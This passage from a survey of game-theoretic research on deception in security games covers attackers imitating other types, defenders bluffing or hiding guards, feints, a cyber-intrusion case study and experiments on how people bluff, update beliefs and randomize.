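Some loss may remain even under a good policy. For example, the game might also have a third type, which gains 2 at target 1 and 1 at target 2. The defender's best coverage of target 1 against this type is 2/3, and type A could get 1 by posing as it. The defender can remove that incentive by using the same coverage against type A, but it then loses 2/3 to type A instead of 1/2.

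Gan and colleagues score a policy by its lowest ratio across attacker types. For each type, they divide the defender's payoff under the policy by what the defender would get if the attacker were honest, after shifting all payoffs so that none is negative. They do not use the defender's lowest payoff as the score because no policy can beat the maximin payoff against an attacker with exactly opposite payoffs, so ignoring deception would look as good as any other policy.

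For a finite list of types, their algorithm finds the highest-scoring policy in polynomial time, and this policy gives every type a reason to be honest. The same problem is NP-hard in general Stackelberg games. If the list is infinite or unknown, they suggest a heuristic. When an apparent type has several equally good targets, the defender steers it towards each of them with some probability, favouring those that are better for the defender. In the running example, type A would then have to attack each target half the time to pass as neutral. Its gain from posing would fall from 1.5 to 1, but posing would still be better for it than being honest.

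Gan and colleagues tested these policies on random games, for example with 50 targets, 10 guards and 100 types. When all the types were random, a defender who ignored manipulation lost very little. When they added a type with payoffs exactly opposite to the defender's, ignoring manipulation hurt the defender much more. The best policy kept the score high, sometimes close to 1, and the heuristic usually scored between the two. The harm from imitation therefore depends heavily on whether the attacker has a useful type to imitate.

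### Posing as a careless attacker

An attacker can also mislead the defender about how carefully it chooses its targets. In the quantal response model, an attacker strikes each target with probability proportional to e^(λ × expected payoff). If λ is 0, it attacks at random, and as λ rises, it chooses the best target more reliably. A defender can estimate λ from past attacks.

*Decoding the Imitation Security Game* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2020) studies a fully rational attacker who imitates one with a lower λ. In its example, an honest attacker always strikes target 1, even if the defender always guards it. The defender gets 10 and the attacker gets 1. If the attacker instead strikes at random, the defender always guards target 2, where an unguarded strike would do it more harm. The attacker's average payoff rises to 4.5 and the defender's falls to −9.5.

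The defender can commit to a coverage for each λ it might estimate, as in Gan and colleagues' remedy. In this example, it could commit to guarding target 1 whatever λ it estimates. Attacking at random would then earn the attacker only 0.5, so it would return to target 1 and the defender would get 10 again. But if the attacker really were careless, this commitment would give the defender −45 on average instead of −9.5.

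Nguyen, Vu and colleagues tested their method on games with 20 to 100 targets and enough guards for 20% or 40% of them, averaging 100 random games for each data point. When the defender ignored deception, the attacker imitated a low λ and gained significantly, while the defender lost significantly. When the defender used its best policy, the attacker imitated a λ close to 10, the highest value allowed, and so behaved almost rationally. This made the defender's payoff much higher, although the paper shows the amounts only in graphs. The attacker had less to gain from deception in games that were closer to zero-sum.

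Follow-up work in 2022 allowed for error in the defender's estimate of the λ that the attacker was imitating, as might happen if rangers found only some of the snares. In simulations, the attacker still earned 61% more by deceiving an unsuspecting defender than by being honest, and uncertainty about the estimate reduced the deceptive attacker's payoff by only 4%. The defender's best policy needed at most two coverages, one for estimates of λ up to a threshold and one for higher estimates. If the defender can commit to this policy and the attacker can imitate any λ, the defender gets at least as much as it would against an honest, fully rational attacker.

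### Deception over several rounds and in mixed data

Nguyen, Butler and Xu (2020), in *Tackling Imitative Attacker Deception in Repeated Bayesian Stackelberg Security Games*, again study a defender who updates its belief about the attacker's hidden type over a fixed number of rounds. The attacker may imitate another type on the defender's list, but must imitate the same type in every round. They give an exact algorithm for the game with an honest attacker and build on it to defend against imitation. For larger games, they reduce computation by looking only a few rounds ahead or by considering only some of the possible attack histories. In their experiments, imitation caused the defender a significant loss, and the defence substantially reduced that loss.

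The requirement to keep up the act matters a great deal. In the two-round running example, type A gets a total of only 0.75 against a naive defender by imitating type B in both rounds, compared with 2.25 by being honest. With only these two types on the list, type A would have no reason to imitate type B.

In *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games* (Butler, Nguyen and Sinha, 2021), the defender fits a single λ to data from several careless but honest attackers and one rational deceiver. Once the defender has chosen its coverage, the deceiver can stop pretending and attack whichever target is best for it.

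The deceiver controls only some of the data, so it can shift the estimate only so far. The fitted λ is the value at which the model's average attacker payoff matches the average in the data. Suppose the deceiver makes one attack for every four honest ones, and expected payoffs range from −1 at the worst target to 4 at the best. If the average in the data is 1.4, the honest attackers' average must lie between (5 × 1.4 − 4)/4 = 0.75 and (5 × 1.4 + 1)/4 = 2, which limits the possible values of their λ. Butler and colleagues narrow this range by keeping only the values for which the observed estimate is the one the deceiver would have wanted. The defender then chooses the coverage that does best against the worst remaining λ, while also allowing for the deceiver's attack.

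The tests used more than 200 random games per data point, with 50 honest attacks under each of five coverages. As the deceiver's share of the attacks grew, the payoff of a defender who ignored deception fell steeply. With the new method, the payoff still fell, but much more gradually. The deceiver in these tests expects a naive defender, and a deceiver that anticipated the new method might choose its attacks differently.

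The defender can also use a no-regret rule, which doesn't estimate types from past attacks. *Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (Chen, Ji and Han, 2026) develops such a rule for a defender who faces an unknown sequence of attackers.

### Why the results differ

These studies make different assumptions about whether the defender foresees deception, whether it can bind itself to a policy, and whether the attacker must keep up its act. The two-round running example shows how much each assumption matters when the defender moves first:

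| Situation | Attacker's total | General-sum defender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Naive defender, attacker must keep up any act | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Naive defender, attacker can drop the act | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| Defender foresees deception but cannot bind itself | 2.5 | 2 |
| Defender foresees deception and binds itself to a plan | 2.5 | 1.67 |

In the last row, the defender announces a plan for both rounds and cannot change it later. It covers both targets evenly in round one, then covers the target just attacked with probability slightly below 2/3 in round two. Each type now does slightly better by attacking its favourite target in both rounds, so the first attack reveals the type. The defender loses 1 in round one and about 2/3 in round two.

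A defender free to change the plan would raise the coverage to 3/4 after learning the type, reducing its second-round loss to 1/2. The attacker would foresee this and hide its type, and the defender would lose 2 in total. The defender therefore benefits from promising not to use everything it learns. The promise does not hurt the attacker, whose total is 2.5 either way. If the defender commits to the plan, myopic attacks are optimal in this example, as in Nguyen and colleagues' theorem, but the theorem lets the defender choose its coverage again in each round.

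The attacker also has to know about the policy and believe it. Gan and colleagues assume that the attacker learns the policy by dealing with the defender repeatedly, or that the defender announces it. In a park, rangers would have to keep to the lower coverage even after they were sure which area a poacher favoured, and poachers would have to notice that the rangers were doing this.

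## Can the defender deceive the attacker?

A defender may have secrets too. A park might have two patrol teams when poachers expect one, or a building's locks might be weaker than they look. The attacker then has to guess the defender's type, such as its number of guards or its cost of protection. In some of these models the defender can also make announcements, whereas the attacker in the repeated game communicates only through its attacks.

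### Truth, silence and lies

*Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) studies a defender with a single target. In each round, the defender pays either for patrols, which last one round, or for barriers, which keep part of their strength in the next round. It then discloses its choice truthfully, keeps it secret, or announces the opposite. The attacker hears the announcement and decides whether to attack. An attack succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e), where e is the strength of the defence.

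The defender is one of two types, and the attacker knows how common each is. The announcement reveals the defender's type if the two types make different announcements, but leaves the attacker's belief unchanged if they make the same one. After an attack, the attacker also updates its belief based on whether the attack succeeded, since success is more likely against a weak defence. In equilibrium, each type chooses the spending and announcement that are best for it given how the attacker responds, and the attacker chooses its best response given its belief.

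In one of their two-round cases, a successful attack gains the attacker 20 and costs the defender 20, and each attack costs the attacker 8. Patrols have strength 2, so an attack on them succeeds a third of the time and loses the attacker 1.33 on average. New barriers have strength 1, so an attack on them succeeds half the time and earns 2. Nine defenders in ten can run patrols at no extra cost. For the tenth, patrols cost 4, perhaps because local voters dislike them. Silence costs 1 and a lie costs 2. In round one, the tenth defender has these main options:

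| Spending and announcement | Cost | Does the attacker attack? | Expected loss, including cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols, announced truthfully | 4 | No | 4 |
| Barriers, announced truthfully | 0 | Yes | 10 |
| Barriers, kept secret | 1 | Yes | 11 |
| Barriers, announced as patrols | 2 | No | 2 |

The tenth defender therefore builds barriers and claims to have patrols. The attacker knows that one such claim in ten is false, but an attack would still succeed only 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 35% of the time. Its expected gain would be 7, which is less than its cost of 8, so the attacker does not attack. The attacker would attack if more than 40% of the defenders who claimed to have patrols were lying.

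Both defender types make the same announcement, so the attacker learns nothing from it and its belief stays at nine to one. The lie therefore does not convince the attacker of anything false. Two attacker types hide in the same way, by attacking with the same probabilities.

Before round two, the attacker sees what the defender built in round one, which exposes the lie. The defender no longer needs it, because the old barriers keep half their strength and, with new ones added, an attack succeeds only 40% of the time. The attacker's expected gain then equals the attack's cost of 8, and in the reported equilibrium it doesn't attack. If the cost were slightly higher, it would strictly prefer not to.

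A claim of patrols can deter a first-round attack only if attacking costs more than 7. Once it costs 10, barriers alone deter the attack, so nobody needs to lie. The lying can last longer if the attacker never learns about past defences or the results of past attacks. With an attack cost of 9, the tenth defender then lies in both rounds. The second lie is needed only because the attacker would attack a defender who announced barriers in round two. That attack would lose money against this defender, who has leftover barriers from round one, so the attacker would attack only if they believed that the barriers were all new. As with unexpected attacks in the repeated game, the result depends on a belief that Bayes' rule does not determine.

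Zhuang and colleagues' examples of secrecy are less convincing. In one, attacks cost 4 and a strong defender's patrols are twice as effective as a weak defender's. The strong defender stays silent in round one and the weak one tells the truth, so the attacker can identify the strong defender and leaves it alone in round two. But a weak defender would gain by staying silent too, giving up 1 to avoid an expected loss of 6 in round two. The published algorithm misses this because it recalculates the attacker's later belief whenever a defender changes its announcement, as if the attacker knew about the change. An attacker who saw only the silence would mistake the weak defender for a strong one.

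Even with this method, Zhuang and colleagues found few equilibria with secrecy or deception, although both are common in practice. They suspect this is partly because they assumed that everyone is fully rational.

### Hiding guards

A defender can also mislead without saying anything, for example by sending out some officers in plain clothes. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) examines when this is better than publicly committing to coverage probabilities.

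In their example, a police station guards three districts. The station loses 12 if an attack succeeds in district A or B and 2 if it succeeds in district C, and the attacker gains the same amount. The station has one patrol unit on half of all days and two on the rest. If the station announces its coverage, then with one unit it splits its time equally between A and B and loses 6 on average. With two units, it covers A and B with probability 7/8 each and C with probability 1/4, and loses 1.5 on average.

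Now suppose a two-unit station always disguises one unit. The attacker sees one marked unit every day and considers both kinds of station equally likely. The one-unit station still splits its time between A and B, while the two-unit station always guards both. An attack on A or B therefore earns 3 on average, more than the 2 available at C, so the attacker never goes to C. The disguise helps the two-unit station, which now loses nothing, without hurting the one-unit station, which still loses 6.

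Commitment can do better than disguise if the game is not zero-sum, because it lets the defender steer the attacker instead of keeping it guessing. Suppose the station gains 8 from catching an attacker in C. With two units and the same announced coverage as before, all three districts are equally attractive, and the usual assumption is that the attacker picks the one the defender prefers. It goes to C, and the station gains 8 × 1/4 − 2 × 3/4 = 0.5, compared with 0 under the disguise.

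Guo and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games, hiding guards is at least as good as commitment for every defender type. They also generated random games with 20 targets and one to eight guards, in which the defender's payoffs were a weighted average of the zero-sum payoffs and unrelated random ones. Hiding guards did better than commitment on average only when the weight on the zero-sum payoffs was above about 0.93. Many security problems may be that close to zero-sum, but a defender who cares about different things from the attacker should usually prefer commitment, provided the attacker can observe it.

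Their game has a single round. In a repeated game where both sides see the guards' positions after each round, the two-unit station would reveal its second unit the first time it used both. Over two rounds of the zero-sum example, it would lose nothing in the first and 1.5 in the second, compared with a total of 3 if it had announced its coverage in both. It could keep the secret by leaving the second unit idle in round one, but it would lose 6 by doing so.

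### Feints

Armies mislead each other with real forces as well as false reports. *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) models an attacker that sends part of its force to the wrong place. Its main example is the 1944 Allied invasion of Normandy. The Allies invented an army group near Dover, with plywood aircraft and inflatable tanks, and dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy. Nineteen German divisions stayed at Calais after the landings began.

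In the model, the attacker divides its force between two targets and knows which one matters more. The defender sees an imperfect signal of where the larger force is going, then divides its own force. The best feint depends on how revealing that signal is.

When the signal is noisy, the attacker feints with only a small part of its force. Suppose the signal points to a target with probability 1/2 + 4(x − 1/2)³, where x is the share of the attacking force sent there, and the defender sends its whole force where the signal points. An attacker that sends its whole force to the important target always meets the whole defence. If it diverts 21% of its force, the signal points to the important target only 60% of the time, so the remaining 79% meets, on average, 60% of the defence. The defender is still right to follow the signal, because it is correct more often than not.

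If the signal almost always points to the target facing the larger force, a small feint is useless. The attacker therefore chooses at random between a full attack on the important target and a weaker one that uses just under half its force. The weaker attack makes the signal point to the less important target. Hendricks and McAfee find that if the defender cares only about its average payoff, the signal then gives no information about which target matters more, yet the defender still responds to it.

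In this case the defender sends about three quarters of its force where the signal points. Both kinds of attack then leave the attacker with an average advantage of about a quarter of its force at the important target. The weaker attack would always be better for the attacker if the defender followed the signal completely, and the full attack would be better if the defender ignored it. Similarly, in the two-round running example, the defender covers the target just attacked with probability 2/3 even though the attack has not changed the defender's belief.

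### Secrets on both sides

*A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) gives both sides a hidden type. In its case study of a chemical plant, a hacker first sends a deceptive email, then tries to gain wider access to the network, and finally falsifies sensor readings to make the plant less profitable without setting off an alarm. The defender cannot tell the hacker from a legitimate user, who also sends emails and asks for access. Neither the hacker nor the legitimate user knows whether the defender is sophisticated or primitive.

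After each stage, both sides see what the other did and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose each starts with even odds on the other's type. A hacker asks for more access with probability 0.8 and a legitimate user with probability 0.4. A sophisticated defender refuses access with probability 3/4 and a primitive one with probability 1/4. If the user asks and the defender refuses, the defender's belief that it faces a hacker rises to 2/3, and the user's belief that the defender is sophisticated rises to 3/4. A hacker may therefore refrain from asking in order to look legitimate, and a primitive defender may refuse access to look sophisticated.

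This makes the game harder to solve than one in which only the attacker has a secret. In Nguyen and colleagues' game, both sides can ignore where the guards stood in the past, and only the attacker needs to plan ahead. If the defender also has a type, its past choices are evidence about that type, so both players must track them and the defender must plan ahead too. The number of histories to consider then grows much faster. Linear programs exist for the zero-sum version with types on both sides, but not for the general-sum version.

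Huang and Zhu's program starts with a guess at both sides' beliefs. It works backwards from the last stage to find the best strategies for those beliefs, then forwards to find the beliefs those strategies would produce, and repeats until the beliefs and strategies are consistent. To save memory, the beliefs depend only on the current situation, such as which computer the user has reached, and not on the full history. The process may not settle on an exact equilibrium, so the program accepts an approximate one with a small epsilon. In an earlier chapter, *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception*, Huang and Zhu (2018) say that if the process does not converge, no equilibrium exists. That does not follow, because such a procedure can fail to find an equilibrium that exists.

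In the final stage of the case study, the hacker becomes more cautious once it thinks the defender is more likely than not to be sophisticated. A primitive defender then benefits from being mistaken for a sophisticated one, and both types can save money on monitoring.

Over all three stages, the defender did best when each side knew the other's type. When only the hacker's type was hidden, a sophisticated defender did up to $55,570 worse. When the defender hid its type as well, the shortfall was $35,570, so deception recovered about 36% of what the defender lost by not knowing the hacker's type. (The paper calls this a 64% reduction, but 64% is the share of the loss that remained.)

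Ordinary security measures also had large effects. A sophisticated defender's payoff was up to 56% higher than a primitive one's, and preventing the hacker from gathering useful information beforehand raised the defender's payoff by up to 41%. Huang and Zhu took the value of sabotage from a simulation of the plant, but they acknowledge that the main difficulty in applying the model is working out the payoffs and available actions at each stage.

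### Claims and actions

If the defender's and attacker's interests are directly opposed and sending a message doesn't change either side's payoffs, rational players learn nothing from messages. Every defender would make any claim that frightened attackers away, so attackers would ignore it. Crawford (2003) shows in *Lying for Strategic Advantage* that lies can still work in this setting if some players are not fully rational, because rational players can exploit those players.

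Defenders' successful deceptions in these models are partly protected against this problem. In the example with patrols and barriers, nine out of ten claims are true, so the attacker does not gain by treating a claim as a bluff. In Guo and colleagues' game, a station can hide a patrol unit but cannot display one it doesn't have, so the attacker can at least trust the units it sees.

An attacker in the repeated game misleads the defender by giving up a better attack, and the defender cannot dismiss the attack it observes as a trick. If it did, neither type of attacker would have a reason to bluff, and the first attack would become reliable evidence of the attacker's type. Hendricks and McAfee make the same argument about feints. If the defender ignored the signal, feinting would waste force, so the attacker would stop feinting and the signal would be worth following again.

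The two kinds of deception also differ in how long they can last. An attacker can compare the defender's claim about patrols with the patrols it later finds, and one false claim may be enough to identify the defender's type. When a poacher raids the south to mislead a ranger, the ranger knows exactly what happened and is unsure only about the reason, so the poacher can keep doing it as long as the benefit of the deception outweighs the lost ivory.

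A defender could also mislead attackers through its actions. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that guarding a less attractive target might not be wasteful if it misled attackers about which targets were valuable. But the guard is then unavailable elsewhere, and the defender bears the loss if the attacker strikes a more valuable target in the meantime.

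## Do people attack and defend as the theory says?

In *Using or Hiding Private Information*, Jacquemet and Koessler (2011) tested the zero-sum theory on 158 people at the University of Strasbourg. They used three games, each with two equally likely types of informed player. According to the theory, the informed player should hide its type in one game, reveal it in another and partly reveal it in the third. Participants kept the same partner and role for 20 repeated games, four of each length from one to five rounds. Both sides saw all past actions, but the uninformed player learned the type and the payoffs only when a game ended.

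### Do attackers hide what they know?

The game that calls for hiding is Renault's first example with the payoffs multiplied by ten. In security terms, one target is worth 10 points to the attacker and the other is worth nothing, and only the attacker knows which is which. A deceptive attack therefore gives up a whole round's payoff. The table shows how often the 33 attackers struck the valuable target in each round, and what they earned:

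| Rounds | Predicted share of attacks, by round | Observed share | Predicted payoff per round | Observed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 97% | 5.00 | 4.62 |
| 2 | 50%, 100% | 89%, 98% | 3.75 | 3.14 |
| 3 | 50%, 50%, 100% | 79%, 87%, 95% | 3.33 | 3.53 |
| 4 | 57%, 57%, 57%, 100% | 73%, 73%, 89%, 98% | 3.21 | 3.09 |
| 5 | 50%, 57%, 57%, 57%, 100% | 58%, 71%, 74%, 85%, 98% | 3.07 | 2.65 |

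Attackers nearly always used their information in the last round, as they should, but they also used it too much in earlier rounds. An earlier two-round experiment by Nick Feltovich found the same. In Jacquemet and Koessler's two-round games, the attackers' average payoff implies that defenders guarded the target attacked in round one about nine times in ten, instead of the predicted three in four. Against such defenders, bluffing in round one would have earned about 9 points in total, compared with about 6 for an honest start, but most attackers did not bluff.

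Knowing the type still helped attackers. Informed attackers averaged 2.65 per round over five rounds, while players in the same role averaged 2.10 in a control version where neither side knew the type. An attacker who always struck the valuable target would have averaged 1 against a defender who learned from the first attack. Jacquemet and Koessler (2013) concluded that payoffs stayed within the predicted limits but did not always match the predicted amounts.

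People came much closer to the theory in the game where the attacker should reveal its type. They chose the best action for the current round at least 94% of the time. This is weak evidence of strategic thinking, because someone who ignored later rounds would do the same.

In the game that calls for partial revelation, the informed players' average choices before the last round were also close to the predicted 75% when the game lasted three or more rounds, but their sequences of choices matched the theory less well. If they had chosen once and then repeated that action, as in Renault's version of this game, about a quarter of the records that uninformed players saw would have been consistently misleading, but only about a tenth were.

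### Do people update their beliefs correctly?

Defenders in the Strasbourg experiment learned from past attacks, and attackers could mislead them. In the game that calls for hiding, attackers earned an average of 2.2 points in a later round if at least half of their earlier attacks had been on the valuable target, and 6.0 if most had been on the worthless one. These figures leave out what the attackers gave up in the earlier rounds.

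*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2020) reports on a messaging game played by 417 participants in Paris. In each of 20 rounds, a sender told a receiver which of two equally likely states was true, and the receiver decided how far to trust the message. One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. The rest were people who gained when the receiver was wrong. In the main version, round five counted five times as much as any other, so a sender could build trust for four rounds and then exploit it.

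Receivers should have become more suspicious in round five, because a sender who had told the truth four times was more likely to be a person about to lie than a truthful computer. Yet on average they acted as if the chance of a lie was a little under 30%, about the same as in round four. Of those who had seen no lies, 57% never became less trusting through round five. Only 24% grew steadily more trusting and then turned cautious in round five.

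Ettinger and Jehiel explain this by supposing that most receivers expected human senders to lie half the time in every round. They had told receivers that this was the average over the whole game. With that assumption, Bayes' rule gives a probability of

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/16) = 0.8

that a sender with four true messages is a computer, and so a 10% chance of a lie in round five. Receivers were more suspicious than that on average, so they also seem to have updated too slowly.

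The evidence therefore supports Bayesian updating only loosely. People revise their beliefs in the right direction, but they can badly misjudge how the other side's behaviour changes over time. A naive defender makes the same kind of mistake by assuming all past attacks were myopic.

Experience helped receivers. Each person played five games, and in the last two, 30% of receivers whom a sender had previously deceived in this way turned cautious in round five, compared with 3% of the others. In another version, where receivers also knew what senders wanted, deceptive senders earned more than other senders in the first two games, but not clearly more in the last three. Equilibrium may therefore describe experienced opponents better than new ones.

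### Do people plan several rounds ahead?

In the main version of Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment, 28% of human senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth, twice the predicted 14%. They averaged 361 points over those five rounds, compared with 292 for senders who lied earlier. In equilibrium, both strategies would have earned the same average score.

These senders seem to have planned ahead. But when the game ended after round five, only 5% used the tactic, although the theory predicts no change. In the longer game, each sender also had to send between 9 and 11 false messages and make the rest true. The shorter game had no such quota, so the quota may have led some senders to send their true messages early.

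Jacquemet and Koessler's attackers also considered the length of the game. They struck the valuable target first in 89% of two-round games but only 58% of five-round games. The uninformed players anticipated the end less well. In the last round of the partial-revelation game, they still bet 34% to 39% of the time that the informed player's action would not match its type, although the informed player no longer has a reason to hide that type.

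People are also poor at exploiting a predictable opponent. In *Security under Uncertainty* (Moisan and Gonzalez, 2017), 927 people recruited online each defended a network against a computer program for 100 rounds. In each round, the defender chose whether to monitor the network and the attacker chose whether to hack it. The defender lost 10 points if it failed to monitor during a hack, lost 2 if it monitored when there was no hack, and gained 3 on average if it monitored during a hack. The game was zero-sum, and neither side had a hidden type.

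Defenders started with 200 points and faced one of three attackers. One hacked at random half the time, and another used the equilibrium probability of 2/15. The third chose the best response to the defender's past choices, like the ERM learners in Ahmadi and colleagues' work. The final scores were:

| Attacker | Average score | Highest expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 67 | 67 |
| Random | 156 | 250 |
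| Adaptive | 132 | 396 |

A defender could guarantee an expected score of 67 against any of the attackers. Of the further points available, people gained about half against the random attacker but only a fifth against the adaptive one. Exploiting the adaptive attacker required a precise pattern of switching, which most people did not find in 100 rounds. Uncertainty made this harder, and the average score against the adaptive attacker was 163 when defenders knew all the payoffs but 107 when they did not know how likely monitoring was to stop a hack.

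Together, the experiments suggest that people do some planning, especially when the plan is as simple as building trust and then breaking it. They give little reason to expect people to calculate the best plan for a whole game.

### Can people randomize accurately?

In equilibrium, defenders in Moisan and Gonzalez's experiment should monitor in two thirds of the rounds. When the payoffs were certain, 65% of people monitored in round one, close to the equilibrium rate, but against an attacker playing the equilibrium strategy, the rate fell to 44% within 20 rounds. This attacker makes both of the defenders' options equally good, so monitoring less did not lower their expected payoff. An attacker who noticed the change could have exploited it, because hacking a network monitored 44% of the time earns about 4.3 points per round, compared with 1.3 in equilibrium.

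In Moisan and Gonzalez's results, defenders scored an average of 67 against the equilibrium attacker, which is what the theory predicts whatever the defender does. The results therefore don't support their conclusion that people find this attacker easy to exploit.

People randomized better against an adaptive attacker, where they had a reason to, than against a random one. Moisan and Gonzalez tested whether each person switched between options about as often as independent random choices would. When payoffs were certain, 26% of people facing the adaptive attacker failed this test in the first 50 rounds, compared with 63% of those facing the random one. Always monitoring is the best response to the random attacker, so failing the test against that attacker was often sensible. People facing the adaptive attacker later moved towards regular alternation, which can be profitable but is predictable.

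Playing each option with the right probability is harder than playing unpredictably. In *Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games* (Liu and Halpern, 2023), 94 people played poachers in two 100-round games each. In each round, they chose one of three to five sites at the same time as a computer ranger, knowing the chance of finding a rhino at each site. They earned one point for catching a rhino and lost one for meeting the ranger. They received a dollar for taking part and ten cents per point.

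Most people visited sites roughly in proportion to the chance of finding a rhino there. In one game, this chance was 0.8 at each of two rich sites and 0.3 at each of two poor ones. A poacher who matched these chances exactly would visit each rich site 36% of the time and each poor site 14%. In equilibrium, the poacher visits the rich sites less often than the poor ones, 21% of the time each compared with 29%, because the ranger concentrates on the rich sites. A ranger who knew that a poacher was matching could reduce the poacher's average payoff from 0.13 to about 0.01 by always guarding one of the rich sites.

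Liu and Halpern argue that limited memory can explain this behaviour. A program that chooses the best response to a small, changing sample of the ranger's past moves also tends to match the chances. The version closest to most people's overall choices kept only two moves in memory and gave extra weight to being caught. But it never returned to a site immediately after being caught there, while people did so 35% of the time. After a successful hunt, it returned 87% of the time and people 49%. Small samples may therefore explain people's average choices but not how they moved from site to site.

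Accurate randomizing is the assumption these experiments strain most, because a player often has no immediate incentive to get the probabilities right.

### Can poaching records reveal deception?

Players in each of these experiments saw the other side's past actions, so none of the experiments tested the assumption of full observation. Poaching records provide a test, and the low detection rates in the Cambodian snare study are already strong evidence against the assumption. It is still unclear whether such incomplete records could show that a poacher was trying to mislead the rangers.

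Researchers often fit attack data with subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), a version of the quantal response model. It replaces the expected payoff with a weighted sum of the target's coverage, reward and penalty, with weights estimated from the data. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (2013) showed, in experiments with 547 people playing 11,102 games, that modelling human attackers can help the defender. But SUQR has no term for an attack's effect on later patrols. If an ivory poacher set decoy snares in the south, the model would represent this as a weak interest in ivory, or as chance.

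The weights can mislead even when nobody is bluffing. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) had people place snares in a simulated park with 25 areas and nine rangers. Participants saw each area's coverage before choosing, as in the Stackelberg version, and played five rounds over several weeks. An average of 38 people completed all five rounds in each setting. People avoided the most heavily guarded areas and chose ones with moderate to very low coverage. But when Kar and colleagues fitted SUQR to these choices, the weight on coverage came out positive, which would imply that people preferred heavily guarded areas. A defender who trusted the fitted weights would have used the same fixed patrols every time. Kar and colleagues improved the model by accounting for how unevenly people perceive probabilities and how they react to past success and failure.

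Real poachers also reacted strongly when rangers confiscated their snares, according to a 2020 study by Xu and colleagues that Liu and Halpern cite. This shows that poachers learn from the past, but not that they choose attacks to influence future patrols.

To identify a deceptive attack, a researcher would need to know who made it, what that person wanted, which target was best at the time, and whether the same person later benefited from a change in patrols. Snare records rarely contain any of this. If a bushmeat hunter leaves the south and an ivory poacher arrives in the north, the record looks the same as if one ivory poacher had set decoys in the south and then moved north.

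Successful deception would also tend to be hard to detect in patrol records. Suppose a poacher sets ten decoy snares in the south while rangers find 20% of snares everywhere. The rangers find two and move their patrols south. The poacher then sets ten snares in the north, where the rangers now find only 10%. The final record shows two snares in the south and one in the north, which suggests a bushmeat hunter.

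Individual poachers are less likely to deceive when there are many of them. In the two-round running example, a deceptive first attack lowers type A's payoff by 1 in the first round and raises it by 1.5 in the second against a naive defender. If the defender responded to the pooled attacks of ten independent poachers, and one attack moved the patrols a tenth as far, the gain would be only about 0.15. The deceptive poacher would still bear the whole loss, while the others shared the benefit. An organized gang could avoid this problem by coordinating its decoys.

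Better evidence would require tracking individual poachers, for example with hidden cameras placed independently of patrol routes. Rangers could also announce that recent attacks would not affect their patrols in some randomly chosen areas. If poachers believed them and made fewer low-value attacks there than elsewhere, that would suggest that some low-value attacks are meant to deceive.
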